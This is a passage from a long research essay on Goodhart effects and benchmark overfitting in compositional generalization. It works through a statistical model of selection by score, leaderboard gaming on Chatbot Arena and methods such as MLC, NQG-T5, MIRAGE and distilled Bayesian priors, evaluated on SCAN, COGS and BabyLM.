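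But a redesign can also improve general ability, and the score looks the same either way. Gao, Schulman and Hilton make a related point in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), where they optimized language models against an imperfect learned judge of quality. If informative answers tend to be longer, the judge may come to reward length, and the model will write longer answers that are no better. They say such a causal effect would behave much like a regressional one in their experiments. On SCAN, finding out whether a redesign improved general ability takes another test, such as the reversed task.

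Falling agreement between benchmark suites does not prove harm, because even a helpful intervention can weaken a correlation. In an example from Manheim and Garrabrant, pupils take two tests whose results correlate partly because some pupils are good at taking tests. A teacher who coaches everyone in test-taking changes that shared cause. The remaining differences come from other sources, so the two sets of marks probably agree less, although nobody has become worse at anything.

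The adversarial variant fits SCAN and COGS least well. Researchers who designed the specialized methods described their assumptions openly, so Furrer and colleagues could mark the methods that used extra knowledge. There is arguably still some conflict of goals, since the field wants networks that generalize while each author also wants a publishable score. Commercial leaderboards are a better example because a company's reputation depends on its rank.

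### A worked example with twenty methods

A small model shows how large the regressional effect can be. The numbers are invented for illustration and are not estimates for any real suite. Suppose that researchers try $n$ methods, and that each method's gain in score over a common baseline is

$$S = G + U.$$

Here $G$ is the general gain, which would hold on other tests of the same ability, and $U$ is the suite-specific gain, which would not. They are independent and normally distributed, with standard deviations $\sigma_G$ and $\sigma_U$. Both have mean zero, so the average method brings no improvement of either kind.

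The variances of independent quantities add up, so $S$ has the variance $\sigma_G^2 + \sigma_U^2$. For normal variables, the best estimate of $G$ from an observed gain $s$ is a fixed fraction of $s$, namely the covariance of $G$ and $S$ divided by the variance of $S$. Since $U$ is independent of $G$, that covariance is just $\sigma_G^2$, and

$$E[G \mid S = s] = \frac{\sigma_G^2}{\sigma_G^2 + \sigma_U^2}\, s.$$

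Let $e_n$ be the expected value of the largest of $n$ draws from a standard normal distribution. For 20 draws it is about 1.87. The winning method then has the expected gains

$$E[S_{\text{best}}] = e_n\sqrt{\sigma_G^2 + \sigma_U^2}, \qquad E[G_{\text{best}}] = \frac{e_n\,\sigma_G^2}{\sqrt{\sigma_G^2 + \sigma_U^2}}.$$

With standard deviations of 2 points for the general part and 6 for the suite-specific part, the variance of $S$ is 40. The winner of 20 shows a gain of about 11.8 points, of which only 4/40, or about 1.2 points, is general. The table gives this case and variations on it.

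| Case | Visible gain of the winner | General gain of the winner |
|---|---|---|
| 20 methods, one suite | 11.8 | 1.2 |
| The same, with tuning that raises $\sigma_U$ to 12 | 22.7 | 0.6 |
| 20 methods, average of four independent suites | 6.7 | 2.1 |
| 200 methods, one suite | 17.4 | 1.7 |
| 20 methods, general gain measured directly | 3.7 | 3.7 |

Tuning to the suite nearly doubles the visible gain and halves the real gain, because it makes the suite-specific differences larger and so more likely to determine which method scores highest. Averaging over four suites does the opposite by dividing the suite-specific variance by four, from 36 to 9, without changing the general part. The best average gain is lower than the 11.8 points on a single suite, but the method that achieves it is the better choice.

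The row with 200 methods shows that testing more methods does no harm in this model. Both gains rise in proportion, and the top scorer remains the best bet, as Garrabrant says of regressional effects in general. It would be a mistake, though, to expect the full 11.8-point gain on the next suite. A supporter of benchmark-driven research could add that small real gains accumulate. Three such rounds, each starting from the last winner, would yield about 3.5 general points and 35 visible ones.

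### If the two parts are correlated

Independence is a strong assumption, since a design that exploits a quirk of SCAN may be better or worse than average at everything else. Let $a$ and $b$ be the variances of the general and suite-specific parts, and $c$ their covariance. The general share of the winner's gain becomes

$$\frac{a + c}{a + b + 2c},$$

which is also the coefficient that Majka and El-Mhamdi derive for selection above a high threshold. With standard deviations of 2 and 6 and a correlation of 0.5, the winner of 20 shows 13.5 points, of which 2.6 are general. With a correlation of −0.5, it shows 9.9 points and has *lost* about 0.7 points of general ability. Selection by score does damage in this example whenever the correlation is below −1/3, because $a + c$ is then negative.

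Majka and El-Mhamdi state their result for a goal that varies more than the discrepancy between proxy and goal. Under that condition, $c$ can't fall below $-a$, which rules out the harmful case. Someone choosing methods on a synthetic suite can't assume that the condition holds. If methods differ more in suite-specific performance than in the goal, as in the example, and the two are negatively correlated strongly enough, higher scores predict worse results on the goal.

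The calculation for four suites also assumes that their suite-specific parts are independent. If those parts have a pairwise correlation of 0.5, the winner's average gain rises from 6.7 points to 9.6, while its general gain falls from 2.1 to about 1.5. Two versions of COGS with different output formats therefore count for less than two unrelated suites.

### When the effect is benign, weak or strong

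The normal distribution is also a mild assumption, because it makes very large suite-specific gains extremely rare. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) showed that normally distributed discrepancies between the proxy and the goal produce only a very weak Goodhart effect, while distributions with heavier tails, where extreme values are more common, can produce a strong one. Majka and El-Mhamdi refine this by examining what happens to the goal as selection on the proxy becomes stricter without limit.

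The effect is absent if the proxy stays informative and the goal rises to its maximum. It is benign if the goal still rises to its maximum but the proxy's correlation with it fades among the cases that remain. The model above shows the benign effect when its parts are independent. The correlation between score and general gain is 0.32 across all methods, but only about 0.11 among methods that gain more than 12 points. The leaders are better than the rest on average, but their ranking is only weakly related to their general gain.

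Majka and El-Mhamdi call the effect weak if the goal stays below some limit short of its maximum no matter how strict the selection is. This happens when the discrepancy has heavy tails, the goal doesn't, and the two are independent. Suppose one of the 20 methods gains 60 points from a quirk of the suite. It will almost certainly win whatever its general gain is, so the winner's expected general gain is close to zero.

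In the strong case, the goal falls to its minimum. Majka and El-Mhamdi construct an example in which large discrepancies occur mostly when the goal is small, so selecting for the proxy selects against the goal. The goal falls faster in their example when the discrepancy's tail is lighter, although a heavier tail makes matters worse when the goal and the discrepancy are independent. Predicting the effect therefore requires knowing how the discrepancy depends on the goal as well as how often extreme discrepancies occur.

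Gains on SCAN have not followed a normal distribution with a spread of six points. Plain networks scored around 1% on "add jump" and several designs scored about 99%, which suggests heavy tails. If the heavy tails were in the general part, the winner would owe its place to real ability, but a score alone doesn't show which part contains the outliers. The theorems also describe proxies that can grow without limit, while accuracy stops at 100%, so they suggest what a researcher could look for but don't predict what will happen. Majka and El-Mhamdi call for measurements of these tails in real applications.

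### Three faults that need different remedies

When people say that a field has "overfitted to its benchmarks", they could mean any of three things. One is that a method has overfitted to the test items and would do worse on new ones from the same source. The ImageNet and Kaggle studies tested for this and found little of it. The remedy is to use fresh or hidden test data and limit how much the scores reveal. Gordienko and colleagues point to the Ladder, a scoring mechanism that Avrim Blum and Moritz Hardt proposed in 2015. It reports a new score only when a submission clearly beats the competitor's previous best, so that small lucky improvements can't guide the next attempt. On COGS, where Csordás and colleagues had to compare settings on the test set, anyone with the grammar can generate new test sentences for a final check.

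Tailoring to one suite is harder to notice, because a tailored method does just as well on new sentences from the same grammar and does worse only on another suite. Hiding the test set doesn't help, because the method fits the grammar rather than the items. The remedy is to choose methods on several suites with different quirks and to keep at least one more suite out of development until the end. Garrabrant points out that a second proxy with independent errors gives an accurate estimate even when the first has been optimized for.

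Rankings also depend on how researchers combine scores from different suites. A method that gains 97 points on SCAN and nothing elsewhere raises its average over four suites by 24 points. If the ranking instead counts how many rivals a method beats on each suite, its result on SCAN can contribute at most a quarter of the possible wins. Gordienko and colleagues found a similar difference on MMLU, an exam-style test for language models covering 57 subjects. By their calculation, the typical model in their comparison would have to train on the test data of 16 subjects to come first by average score, and on about 44 to come first by the share of rivals beaten. But counting wins treats a lead of half a point the same as a lead of fifty, which would reward noise on splits where most models score near zero.

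The remaining fault is a suite that was invalid from the start, so its scores mislead even about the first network tested, before any selection. For example, the extra symbols in COGS's variable names lowered a Transformer's accuracy although they added nothing to the meaning. Under Manheim and Garrabrant's definition, this isn't a Goodhart effect, because optimization can't destroy a relationship that never existed. New sentences with the same symbols, or other suites that copied the notation, would reproduce the problem, so researchers have to repair or replace the suite.

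The faults interact. Designers can exploit an irrelevant feature in an invalid suite, and selection by score will favor designs that exploit it. But a researcher who misdiagnoses the fault can put a lot of effort into a remedy that doesn't fix it.

### Selective submission on Chatbot Arena

The clearest recent evidence of selection by score comes from Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard for language models. Visitors type in a prompt and vote for the better of two anonymous answers, and a statistical model turns the votes into a score for each language model. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that the Arena let some companies test several variants of a model privately and publish only the best result. It counted 27 private variants from Meta in the run-up to the Llama 4 release.

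To test the effect of this practice, Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B without telling the organizers. The copies scored 1,069 and 1,052, and four other models ranked between them. Each score had a margin of error of around 20 points, so the gap was not unusual. Still, a company that can withdraw the lower score can rank above those four models without improving its own. Two variants of a larger model scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models between them, though the higher score may partly reflect a better variant.

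The benefit grows with the number of variants, for the same reason that the winner of 200 methods shows a larger gain than the winner of 20. Its size is uncertain, since *The Leaderboard Illusion* reports a simulated gain of about 100 points from 10 variants in one place and about 50 points from 20 variants in another.

In another experiment, Singh and colleagues studied tailoring by fine-tuning one model on three data mixtures. They tested each version on ArenaHard, a set of difficult prompts from the Arena, and on MMLU.

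| Share of Arena data in the fine-tuning mixture | Win rate on ArenaHard | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

Training on Arena data more than doubled the win rate against a fixed opponent but did not improve MMLU scores. Singh and colleagues conclude that the gains are highly specific. That may be too strong, because MMLU is multiple-choice, and a model could get better at open-ended conversation in general without getting better at multiple-choice questions. Conversational prompts from a different group of users would have been a fairer test.

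Companies can prepare for the Arena even though its users can ask anything. Of the prompts from December 2024, 7.3% turned up word for word the next month, so a company with a large sample of past prompts knows part of the next test. Singh and colleagues want the Arena to publish every score, including those of private variants, and to limit how many variants a company can test at once. They disclose that several of them had entered their own models from Cohere, a competitor of the companies they criticize. Their data end in April 2025, so they don't show how the Arena operates now.

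A research group working on SCAN can do the same thing without special access. If it tries 20 designs and publishes the best, readers see one score and cannot correct for the other 19. They could make at least a rough correction if the group reported how many designs it tried.

### Domain generalization

Domain generalization is a problem in image recognition that is closely related to the compositional split. A model trains on several kinds of images, such as photographs, cartoons and paintings, and is tested on a kind it hasn't seen, such as sketches. By 2020 researchers had published many algorithms for this, often reporting improved accuracy. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Ishaan Gulrajani and David Lopez-Paz, 2020) then compared a range of them under equal conditions. Carefully tuned ordinary training, which pools all the images and minimizes the average error, did about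 as well as the best specialized algorithms.

Much of the difficulty was in choosing settings. A researcher has no validation images from the unseen domain, and choosing settings with the test images defeats the point of the test. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz argued that a domain generalization algorithm is incomplete without a rule for choosing its settings. COGS had the same problem, and there too an ordinary network improved greatly with better training. The parallel suggests that some published gains in both fields came from uneven tuning.

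*Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* (2025), by Olawale Salaudeen, Sanmi Koyejo and colleagues, complicates that lesson. On many of these benchmarks, out-of-distribution accuracy rises almost linearly with in-distribution accuracy. If the test domain penalized shortcuts, a model that relied on them more heavily would do better on familiar images and worse on new ones. Salaudeen and colleagues conclude that most of the popular benchmarks they examined are poorly suited to testing robustness to shortcuts. If so, the success of ordinary training in 2020 is weak evidence about whether specialized algorithms can prevent reliance on shortcuts, and the main problem was an invalid test rather than too much selection by score.

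SCAN and COGS would pass this check. Networks with nearly identical in-distribution scores get anything from 0 to 99% on "add jump", so in-distribution accuracy doesn't determine the result. But a benchmark can separate models by something other than the ability it is meant to measure. Gordienko and colleagues cite 2026 work by Diddee and colleagues, which found that benchmarks that appear to test the same subject can capture only narrow parts of it and may rank models differently. This agrees with what Sun and colleagues found for compositional benchmarks.

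### Whether a good benchmark can withstand optimization

Some researchers reply that Goodhart's law is a warning about bad measures. *Brain-Model Evaluations Need the NeuroAI Turing Test* (Feather, Khosla and colleagues, 2025) defends benchmarks that compare the internal activity of neural networks with brain recordings. Scores on these benchmarks have levelled off or even fallen in several areas, but they should have kept rising if modelers had learned to game them. Simple manipulations of the models also haven't produced a perfect match. The largest improvements came from general advances in AI, such as networks trained to classify photographs, and different ways of measuring similarity have mostly supported the same conclusions.

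Feather and colleagues also compare each score with a ceiling, the similarity between one brain and another. A model that has reached the ceiling has nothing left to gain on that dataset, and they advise moving on to harder data rather than trying to gain the last few points. This is good advice for SCAN as well, because "add jump" can't show any further improvement in a method that already scores 100%.

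They are defending their own proposal, and their evidence has more than one explanation. Scores may level off because a measure is hard to game, but also because few people are trying, or because little that modelers can change affects the measure. For example, ordinary networks scored close to zero for years on the COGS case that uses phrases like "the cake on the plate" as subjects. This strong resistance to optimization came partly from the notation and the lack of variety in the training set.

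The worked example supports a more limited version of the reply. If the suite-specific standard deviation were 2 points instead of 6, the best of 20 methods would show a gain of 5.3 points, and half of it would be general. Researchers can therefore do a lot of selection on a benchmark with small suite-specific differences before the results become seriously misleading. But those differences depend on the methods as well as the suite, and people keep inventing methods after the designer has finished the suite.

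## Whether methods built on principles generalize more widely

A method derived from a principle should be less likely than one found by trial and error to improve results on only one benchmark suite, because its main idea existed before anyone saw the scores. But researchers can't check this by sorting methods into principled and benchmark-driven ones, because many are both. Gordon and colleagues started from a symmetry and Russin and colleagues from research on the brain, but both groups developed their networks on SCAN. CGPS, which separates syntax from meaning as Russin's network does, did worse than ordinary networks on another benchmark, CFQ.

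A principle leaves many details open, and researchers tend to fill them in from the benchmark they are working on. The idea that similar words are interchangeable doesn't settle which words are similar, so Gordon and colleagues supplied a list of SCAN's verbs. CGPS is based on separating meaning and order, but it also assumes that every output word comes from some input word. That assumption doesn't follow from the principle and isn't true of CFQ. To judge whether a principled method will work elsewhere, one has to know what its designers added to the principle and how much of that they would have to redo for a new task.

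### Practice with invented languages

The best-known principled method of recent years is meta-learning for compositionality (MLC), which Lake and Baroni presented in *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network* (*Nature*, 2023). It develops Lake's 2019 idea of training a network on many small tasks. The principle is that combining words systematically is a skill a network can acquire through practice.

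Each training episode is a small invented language. A program writes a random grammar in which four words stand for one symbol each and three words act as functions. For example, a function might take the words on either side of it and produce their symbols in the order right, left, right, left, left. The program then uses the grammar to generate 14 study examples and 10 queries. An ordinary Transformer reads the study examples together with a query and has to answer the query. After training on 100,000 such languages, the network's weights are fixed, so it has to work out any new language from the study examples.

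Lake and Baroni compared this network with people on the task with "fep", "blicket" and "kiki", using a grammar they had kept out of training. People answered correctly 80.7% of the time. The best of ten trained networks was correct 82.4% of the time when it sampled answers in proportion to their probability, and always correct when it gave its most probable answer. On answers longer than any study example, people scored 72.5% and the network scored 77.8% when sampling.

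The network also made some of the mistakes people make, but Lake and Baroni had trained it to. For a fifth of the practice queries, they replaced the correct answer with one that imitated a human error, such as translating a command word for word. Even so, word-for-word translation accounted for 56.3% of the network's errors, compared with 24.4% of people's. A simpler model, given the correct grammar and the same procedure for making errors, predicted people's answers about as well as the network did.

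MLC did better than this simpler model on the commands that people had interpreted without any examples. For this test, Lake and Baroni trained the network on most participants' answers and had it predict those of the others. The result shows that a standard network can learn human preferences too irregular for a short list of rules. It doesn't explain where people get these preferences, and Lake and Baroni say that they are modeling adults' skills rather than how adults acquired them.

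*The dynamic interplay between in-context and in-weight learning in humans and neural networks* used meta-learning on a different task, one taken from human experiments. The network correctly handled combinations of colors and animals that its study examples left out. Like people, it did better when related examples came in blocks than when they were mixed. So the approach isn't limited to Lake and Baroni's invented words, although this network, too, was first trained on a range of similar tasks.

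### The same method on SCAN and COGS

For SCAN, Lake and Baroni shuffled the meanings of verbs and directions, much as Lake had done with verbs in 2019. For COGS, they shuffled words within four classes, one of which contained 406 common nouns. They also occasionally turned a common noun into a name and removed its article, so that the network would learn to use names and common nouns in place of each other.

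| Test | Plain Transformer | MLC |
|---|---|---|
| SCAN, "add jump" | 0.7% | 99.8% |
| SCAN, "around right" | 48.9% | 99.96% |
| SCAN, "opposite right" | 0.0% | 99.9% |
| COGS, 18 lexical cases | 93.9% | 99.1% |
| SCAN, length | not reported | 0% |
| COGS, three structural cases | not reported | 0% |

MLC's zeros are as informative as its high scores. On the length split, it did worse than the recurrent network that scored 20.8% in 2017. On COGS, it scored 99.1% on 18 cases and 0% on the other three. Its average was therefore about 85%, only four points above what Csordás and colleagues got by training a plain Transformer properly.

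Lake and Baroni tested their method on several benchmarks. The general procedure transferred, but each benchmark needed new training data and a newly trained network. Applying the method to a new task would require deciding which words to shuffle, and the shuffling would not help if the difficulty lay in sentence structure.

### Whether the practice supplies the answer

One objection to MLC is that the practice episodes contain the bias that the test is supposed to detect. A network trained on thousands of shuffles of "jump", "run" and "walk" has learned that any of them can appear wherever another can, and "add jump" tests little else. The same objection applies to the invented languages, because the practice and test grammars all use single-symbol words and functions with one or two arguments. Furrer and colleagues had objected to earlier meta-learning methods on similar grounds.

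Lake and Baroni concede much of this in their paper. They conclude that the method succeeds when a new episode is in-distribution relative to the practice episodes, even if its queries are out-of-distribution relative to its own study examples. They also write that meta-learning alone will not allow a standard network to handle episodes that differ systematically from those it practiced on. This explains the pattern in the table, because the shuffling changed which words appeared where but never produced a longer command or a new structure.

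They also have evidence that the training material alone isn't enough. They trained the same kind of Transformer on all of it, but without including the study examples alongside each query. After further training on the 14 examples of the human task, it still got none of the test commands right. It had trained on the same languages as MLC but never had to infer a word's meaning from examples. Another version, trained only to copy answers from the study examples, predicted people's responses far worse than MLC did.

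MLC therefore shows that a network can learn a compositional bias from examples instead of having it built into the architecture, which is a real answer to Fodor and Pylyshyn. But it will generalize more widely only if its training is varied enough to cover whatever comes later. Supporters of general-purpose models rely on much the same thing, and Lake and Baroni suggest alternating a large language model's ordinary training with MLC-style episodes.

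### Grammars that handle new structures

MLC failed on the cases that explicit grammars handle best. A rule for "and" works at any length, and a rule that accepts any noun phrase as a subject will accept "the cake on the plate".

In 2021 Peter Shaw and colleagues at Google combined such a grammar with T5 in a system called NQG-T5. The grammar, NQG, learns rules that pair a pattern of words with a pattern of output. It starts by treating whole training examples as rules, then splits them into smaller, reusable ones as long as this makes the grammar more compact. On SCAN it might learn a rule that pairs "x twice" with the translation of x written twice. A neural network chooses between the possible analyses of a sentence. If the grammar can't analyse the sentence, T5 produces the output instead.

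Shaw and colleagues were unusual in testing their method on human-written questions as well as synthetic ones. They complained that researchers had tested most specialized architectures only on synthetic data, and created new compositional splits of GeoQuery and Spider, which Sun and colleagues later used. The grammar-based model NQG solved SCAN's compositional splits, including the length split, and the hybrid of NQG and T5 outperformed T5 alone on GeoQuery. On Spider, the hybrid did about as well as T5 alone because the grammar could analyse almost none of the questions.

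These results illustrate a trade-off between strictness and coverage. Suppose that the grammar answers a share $c$ of the questions and gets a share $p$ of those right, while T5 would get a share $q$ of the same questions right. The hybrid then gains

$$c\,(p - q)$$

over T5. If a grammar covers 40% of the questions and gets 95% of them right where T5 would get 60%, the gain is 14 points. If it covers 1%, the gain can't exceed one point, however reliable the rules are. (These figures are only an illustration.)

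SCAN has 13 words and a single way of saying each thing, so a small grammar can cover all of it. People asking about geography may write "Which states border Texas?", "What are the neighbours of Texas?" or "texas borders what". A strict grammar needs a rule for each of these patterns, and a small training set won't contain every pattern. Looser rules cover more questions but also accept wrong analyses.

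Qiu, Shaw and colleagues later reduced the trade-off by using a learned grammar to generate extra training examples for T5. Because T5 produces every final answer, it can apply some of what it learned from the grammar to phrasings the grammar doesn't cover. On two realistic tasks, this worked better than using the grammar first and T5 only when the grammar failed.

In *Compositional Generalization Requires Compositional Parsers*, Weißenhorn and colleagues (2022) tested a stricter kind of system, the AM parser, on COGS. The parser gives each word a small piece of a graph with labelled gaps. A neural network predicts which piece fills which gap, and fixed operations join the pieces into the meaning of the sentence. Attaching "on the plate" to "the cake" produces a piece that fits wherever "the cake" would, including the subject's gap. The parser was nearly perfect on the structural cases, while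 ordinary sequence-to-sequence networks failed them even when they only had to predict the sentence's syntax.

The AM parser is also a principled method that wasn't developed on COGS, the suite where it performed best. Its designers had built it years earlier to analyse real English sentences that linguists had annotated with graphs. They had to convert COGS's formulas into graphs before using the parser on them.

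The word "requires" in the title is too strong. On the hardest structural case, an ordinary Transformer reached 92% when trained on Moisio and colleagues' more varied data, while the 2026 grammar-based system scored zero.

### Passing a Bayesian learner's preferences to a network

In *Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks* (2025), Thomas McCoy, one of the designers of the HANS test, and the psychologist Thomas Griffiths tried to get both strictness and coverage from one system. They begin with a Bayesian model, which assigns every hypothesis a probability, called the prior, before seeing any data and then updates it. Such models learn quickly from a few examples but become too slow to be practical on large amounts of real text.

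The prior in this case covers formal languages, which are sets of strings defined by a rule. For example, AB, ABAB, ABABAB and so on make up the language "one or more copies of AB". The model builds languages out of a few operations, such as repetition, and gives higher probability to languages with simpler rules, meaning those that need fewer operations.

McCoy and Griffiths draw thousands of languages from this prior and use them to find good starting weights for an LSTM. In each round, they copy the network, train the copy briefly on sentences from one language, and test it on other sentences from that language. They then adjust the original network so that a new copy would learn that language better. After 25,000 rounds, a copy should need only a few examples to learn any language of this general kind.

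They tested the resulting network on 56 formal languages from Yuan Yang and Steven Piantadosi's earlier work on a Bayesian learner. The network needed about as many examples as that learner, whereas the same LSTM with random starting weights needed about ten times as many. The network took at most five minutes per language, while the Bayesian learner took up to seven days.

McCoy and Griffiths then trained the network on 8.6 million words that English-speaking parents had said to their children. The formal languages had at most ten symbols each, so this is a much bigger step than moving from one split of SCAN to another. The preprint, McCoy and Griffiths (2023), shows a small overall benefit. Perplexity (lower is better) was 19.67 with the special starting weights and 19.75 with random ones. The gap was wider for a small network trained on one thirty-second of the text, where perplexity was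 51.2 with the special weights and 57.4 with random ones.

The bias helped most where McCoy and Griffiths expected it to. Since one of the operations repeats a unit any number of times, they predicted that the network would be better at nested phrases such as "the book on the chair in the room by the kitchen". It was better in most of their 12 tests of such phrases, especially at greater depths. On one set of English test sentences, removing the nested ones almost eliminated its advantage (73.3% against 73.2%). A principle that lets researchers predict where a method will help is more useful than a higher average, because they then know when to use the method.

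### What the network took from the prior

Two comments dispute how much the network learned from the Bayesian model. *Does distilling Bayesian priors into language models support rapid language learning?* argues that the simulations do not support the claim about English. The small gain on the full set of sentences lends this argument some support.

The other comment is about the formal languages. Tarshish and colleagues (2026), in *Comment on "Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks"*, point out that a prior normally influences all of learning, by weighing a hypothesis's simplicity against its fit to the data. McCoy and Griffiths's method changes only where learning starts. After that, the network is trained only to fit its examples, and nothing keeps its rules simple.

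If so, longer training should make generalization worse. McCoy and Griffiths had trained the network for only 6 to 15 passes over the examples, depending on how many there were. Well and colleagues continued for about 50 more passes and found that the network's predictions on new strings got worse, most clearly in languages where few test strings had also occurred in training. A Bayesian learner doesn't normally get worse in this way.

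They also object to the score. It compares the 25 most frequent strings of a language with the 25 to which the network assigns the highest probability, and many of those strings also occur in the training data. As a harder test, they used the language in which some number $n$ of As is followed by exactly $n$ Bs, and checked whether the network predicted the end of the string after the $n$th B.

| Training strings | Largest $n$ in training | Original score (1 is perfect) | Largest $n$ at which the network stopped correctly |
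|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4 | 0.68 | 51 |
| 100 | 9 | 0.84 | 39 |
| 1,000 | 16 | 1.00 | 38 |
| 10,000 | 25 | 1.00 | 42 |
| 100,000 | 37 | 1.00 | 45 |

The Bayesian learner finds the actual rule, so it would stop correctly for any $n$. The network counts approximately and stops too early on long strings. Ten thousand times as much training data didn't improve this, although an LSTM can in principle count exactly.

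This is convincing evidence that the network doesn't match the Bayesian learner. It is less damaging to the claim that the special starting weights help, because McCoy and Griffiths trained and scored the ordinary LSTM in the same way. And a network that has seen at most four As in a row and then counts correctly to 51 has clearly learned more than a list of strings. (Well and colleagues used one of the 40 published networks, chosen at random, and some of them have proposed a different way of training networks to prefer simple rules.)

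A network trained by meta-learning to acquire a prior for simple rules may learn something that has little to do with that prior. *Meta-Learning Neural Mechanisms rather than Bayesian Priors* (Goodale et al., 2025) found that this training gives a network reusable mechanisms, such as counters. Training on a single formal language could help as much as training on 5,000 if that language encouraged a useful mechanism. If the benefit came from a preference for simple rules, one language should have been a poor substitute for thousands. A method can therefore work for a reason other than the principle behind it, and the principle is then a poor guide to where else the method will work.

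### Methods from 2025 and 2026

Noviello, Beger and colleagues (2025) present MIRAGE in *A Neuroscience-Inspired Dual-Process Model of Compositional Generalization*. They modelled it on the division of labour between brain regions for fast recognition and slow, deliberate reasoning. One component is a small Transformer that finds which rule applies next. The other stores the list of rules and their order of priority outside the Transformer, so training can't distort them.

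Given "walk right twice after turn left", MIRAGE first processes "walk right" and "turn left", replacing each with a placeholder. It then applies "twice" to the first placeholder and uses "after" to put the two parts in order. The Transformer trains on shallow commands from random grammars, never on SCAN's commands, but it can still handle deep commands because it performs only one step at a time.

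MIRAGE scored over 99% on every split that Noviello and colleagues tested, including the length split, where MLC had scored zero. But these scores depend on a complete and correct set of rules. When they randomly shifted the number of words that each rule takes on either side by one or two, accuracy fell from 99.6% to less than 0.1%. MIRAGE includes two programs that can extract the rules from SCAN's examples, which is feasible because SCAN's rules have no exceptions. Noviello and colleagues tested MIRAGE only on SCAN, so it is unknown how well it would perform on a language whose rules it can only approximate.

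Katrapati and Shrivastava base their method for finding templates on a principle from construction grammar, a theory in which speakers know a stock of partly filled patterns such as "the Xer the Yer". They search SCAN's training commands for patterns of up to four words with open slots, such as "_ around _ twice", and prefer those whose translations stay about the same length when different words fill the slots. A Transformer then learns to translate the patterns, and a lexicon taken from the one-word commands fills the slots afterwards.

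With 39% of the training data, this method reached 40.7% accuracy on "add jump", not far below the 47.8% it reached with all the data. On "around right", a similar reduction cut accuracy from about 20% to 9.4%. Some of the errors come from "turn around right", which has the same form as "walk around right" but a different kind of translation. The method was developed and tested only on SCAN, and it depends on the same one-word commands that made GECA work.

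An and Du (2026), in *Representational Homomorphism Predicts and Improves Compositional Generalization In Transformer Language Model*, start from Frege's principle itself. If it holds inside a network, the network's internal representation of "jump twice" should be predictable from its representations of "jump" and "twice". They measure how far this fails with the homomorphism error,

$$\mathrm{HE} = E\big[\, d\big(\Phi(e_1 \circ e_2),\ \Phi(e_1) \star \Phi(e_2)\big)\,\big].$$

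Here $\Phi(e)$ is the network's representation of an expression $e$, $e_1 \circ e_2$ is the combined expression, and $d$ is the distance between two representations. The operation $\star$ is a small function that An and Du train to predict the representation of the combined expression from those of its parts. An error of zero means its predictions are always exact.

They trained small Transformers on their own simplified version of SCAN and inserted meaningless words into the training commands. As they added more of these words, the error rose and accuracy on longer commands fell from about 47% to 42%. The error accounted for 73% of the variation in accuracy across noise levels, though accuracy varied by only about five points. Adding the error to the training loss raised accuracy by a statistically significant amount ($p = 0.023$).

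This improvement may not confirm the principle. In the version used for training, the target for "jump twice" is the average of the representations of "jump" and "twice", and $\star$ receives both as input. If the code matches the equations, $\star$ could match the target by computing an average, whatever the network had learned. An and Du tested the method only on their own data, and they say that how it behaves in large pretrained models is an open question.

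### What a fair comparison would need

The range of tests varies widely, and so does the help that each method received.

| Method | Tested on | Help beyond an ordinary network and the training set |
|---|---|---|
| MLC | Invented languages, SCAN, COGS | Practice episodes designed for each test |
| NQG-T5 | SCAN, GeoQuery, Spider | A procedure for learning a grammar |
| AM parser | Annotated English, COGS | Fixed operations on graphs, and answers rewritten as graphs |
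| Distilled prior | 56 formal languages, English | Practice on languages drawn from the prior |
| MIRAGE | SCAN | Practice on random grammars and a correct set of rules |
| Templates | SCAN | A lexicon and a search for patterns |
| Homomorphism training | A simplified SCAN | Labelled pairs of verbs and modifiers |

The most widely tested methods were mostly designed with other material in mind, such as real questions or parents' speech. This may have more to do with the researchers than with principles. Researchers who care about human language will look for tests that include it, and methods that fail those tests are less likely to be published.

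A fair comparison would first give every method the same data, counting hand-written knowledge as data. If MLC's designers may use the fact that SCAN's verbs are interchangeable, an ordinary network should get that fact too, for instance through extra examples with the verbs swapped. GECA reached 87% on "add jump" in roughly this way. Noviello and colleagues gave a plain Transformer MIRAGE's rules in its input, and it got almost no "jump" commands right. But that Transformer had not practiced on other grammars, so it had only half of MIRAGE's help, the rules without the practice.

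Each method would also need the same amount of tuning. When Lake and Baroni trained a plain Transformer on the 14 examples of the human task, they rightly favored it by using the test answers to pick its best weights, and it still scored zero. An and Du used the same general settings with and without their training term, but they chose which layers the term applies to based on what worked well in practice, and the ordinary network had no comparable setting to tune.

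Finally, someone other than the designers should choose the test after the method is fixed. The long strings of As and Bs nearly meet this condition, and they exposed a weakness that the original score had hidden. SLOG was a similar test for the AM parser, although several of SLOG's creators had also worked on the COGS comparison. The parser kept its lead on SLOG, scoring 70.8% against 40.6% for the best Transformer, pretrained ones included, but its accuracy on new structures was no longer near-perfect.

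## What happened when evaluations were built to reward generalization

Two contests have imposed some of these conditions on all entrants. The BabyLM Challenge limits the training text to roughly the amount a child hears, and ARC-AGI sets unfamiliar puzzles and keeps some of them private. Both measure more than compositional generalization, but their several years of published results give some idea of whether researchers build different systems when the scoring changes.

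### A contest with a child's share of text

A group of researchers that includes Linzen has run BabyLM every year since 2023. *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (Warstadt, Mueller and colleagues, 2025) describes the first round. Teams in the Strict track trained a language model on the organizers' collection of just under 100 million words, and teams in the Strict-Small track used a tenth of it. More than half of the text was transcribed or scripted speech. A third track, Loose, also allowed other material, such as images or music. If a team used a parser or another tool trained on language, the tool's training text counted towards the word limit.

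Two of the tests were public from the start. One, BLiMP, pairs an acceptable English sentence with a slightly different unacceptable one, and a model passes if it gives the acceptable sentence the higher probability. The other was a selection of tasks from GLUE and SuperGLUE, for which teams could fine-tune their models. The organizers kept further tests hidden until about two weeks before the planned deadline, to avoid rewarding models that had overfitted to the public ones.

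One hidden test, MSGS, measures inductive bias directly. A model might learn from "The big dog barked", labelled 1, and "A dog barked", labelled 0. The label could depend on the adjective or on the word "the". The model's label for "A big dog barked" then shows which rule it learned, much as the questions about zebras did for McCoy and colleagues. Scores run from −1, for a model that always follows surface features such as the presence of "the", to 1, for one that always follows linguistic features.

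BabyLM follows some of Linzen's 2020 proposals more closely than others.

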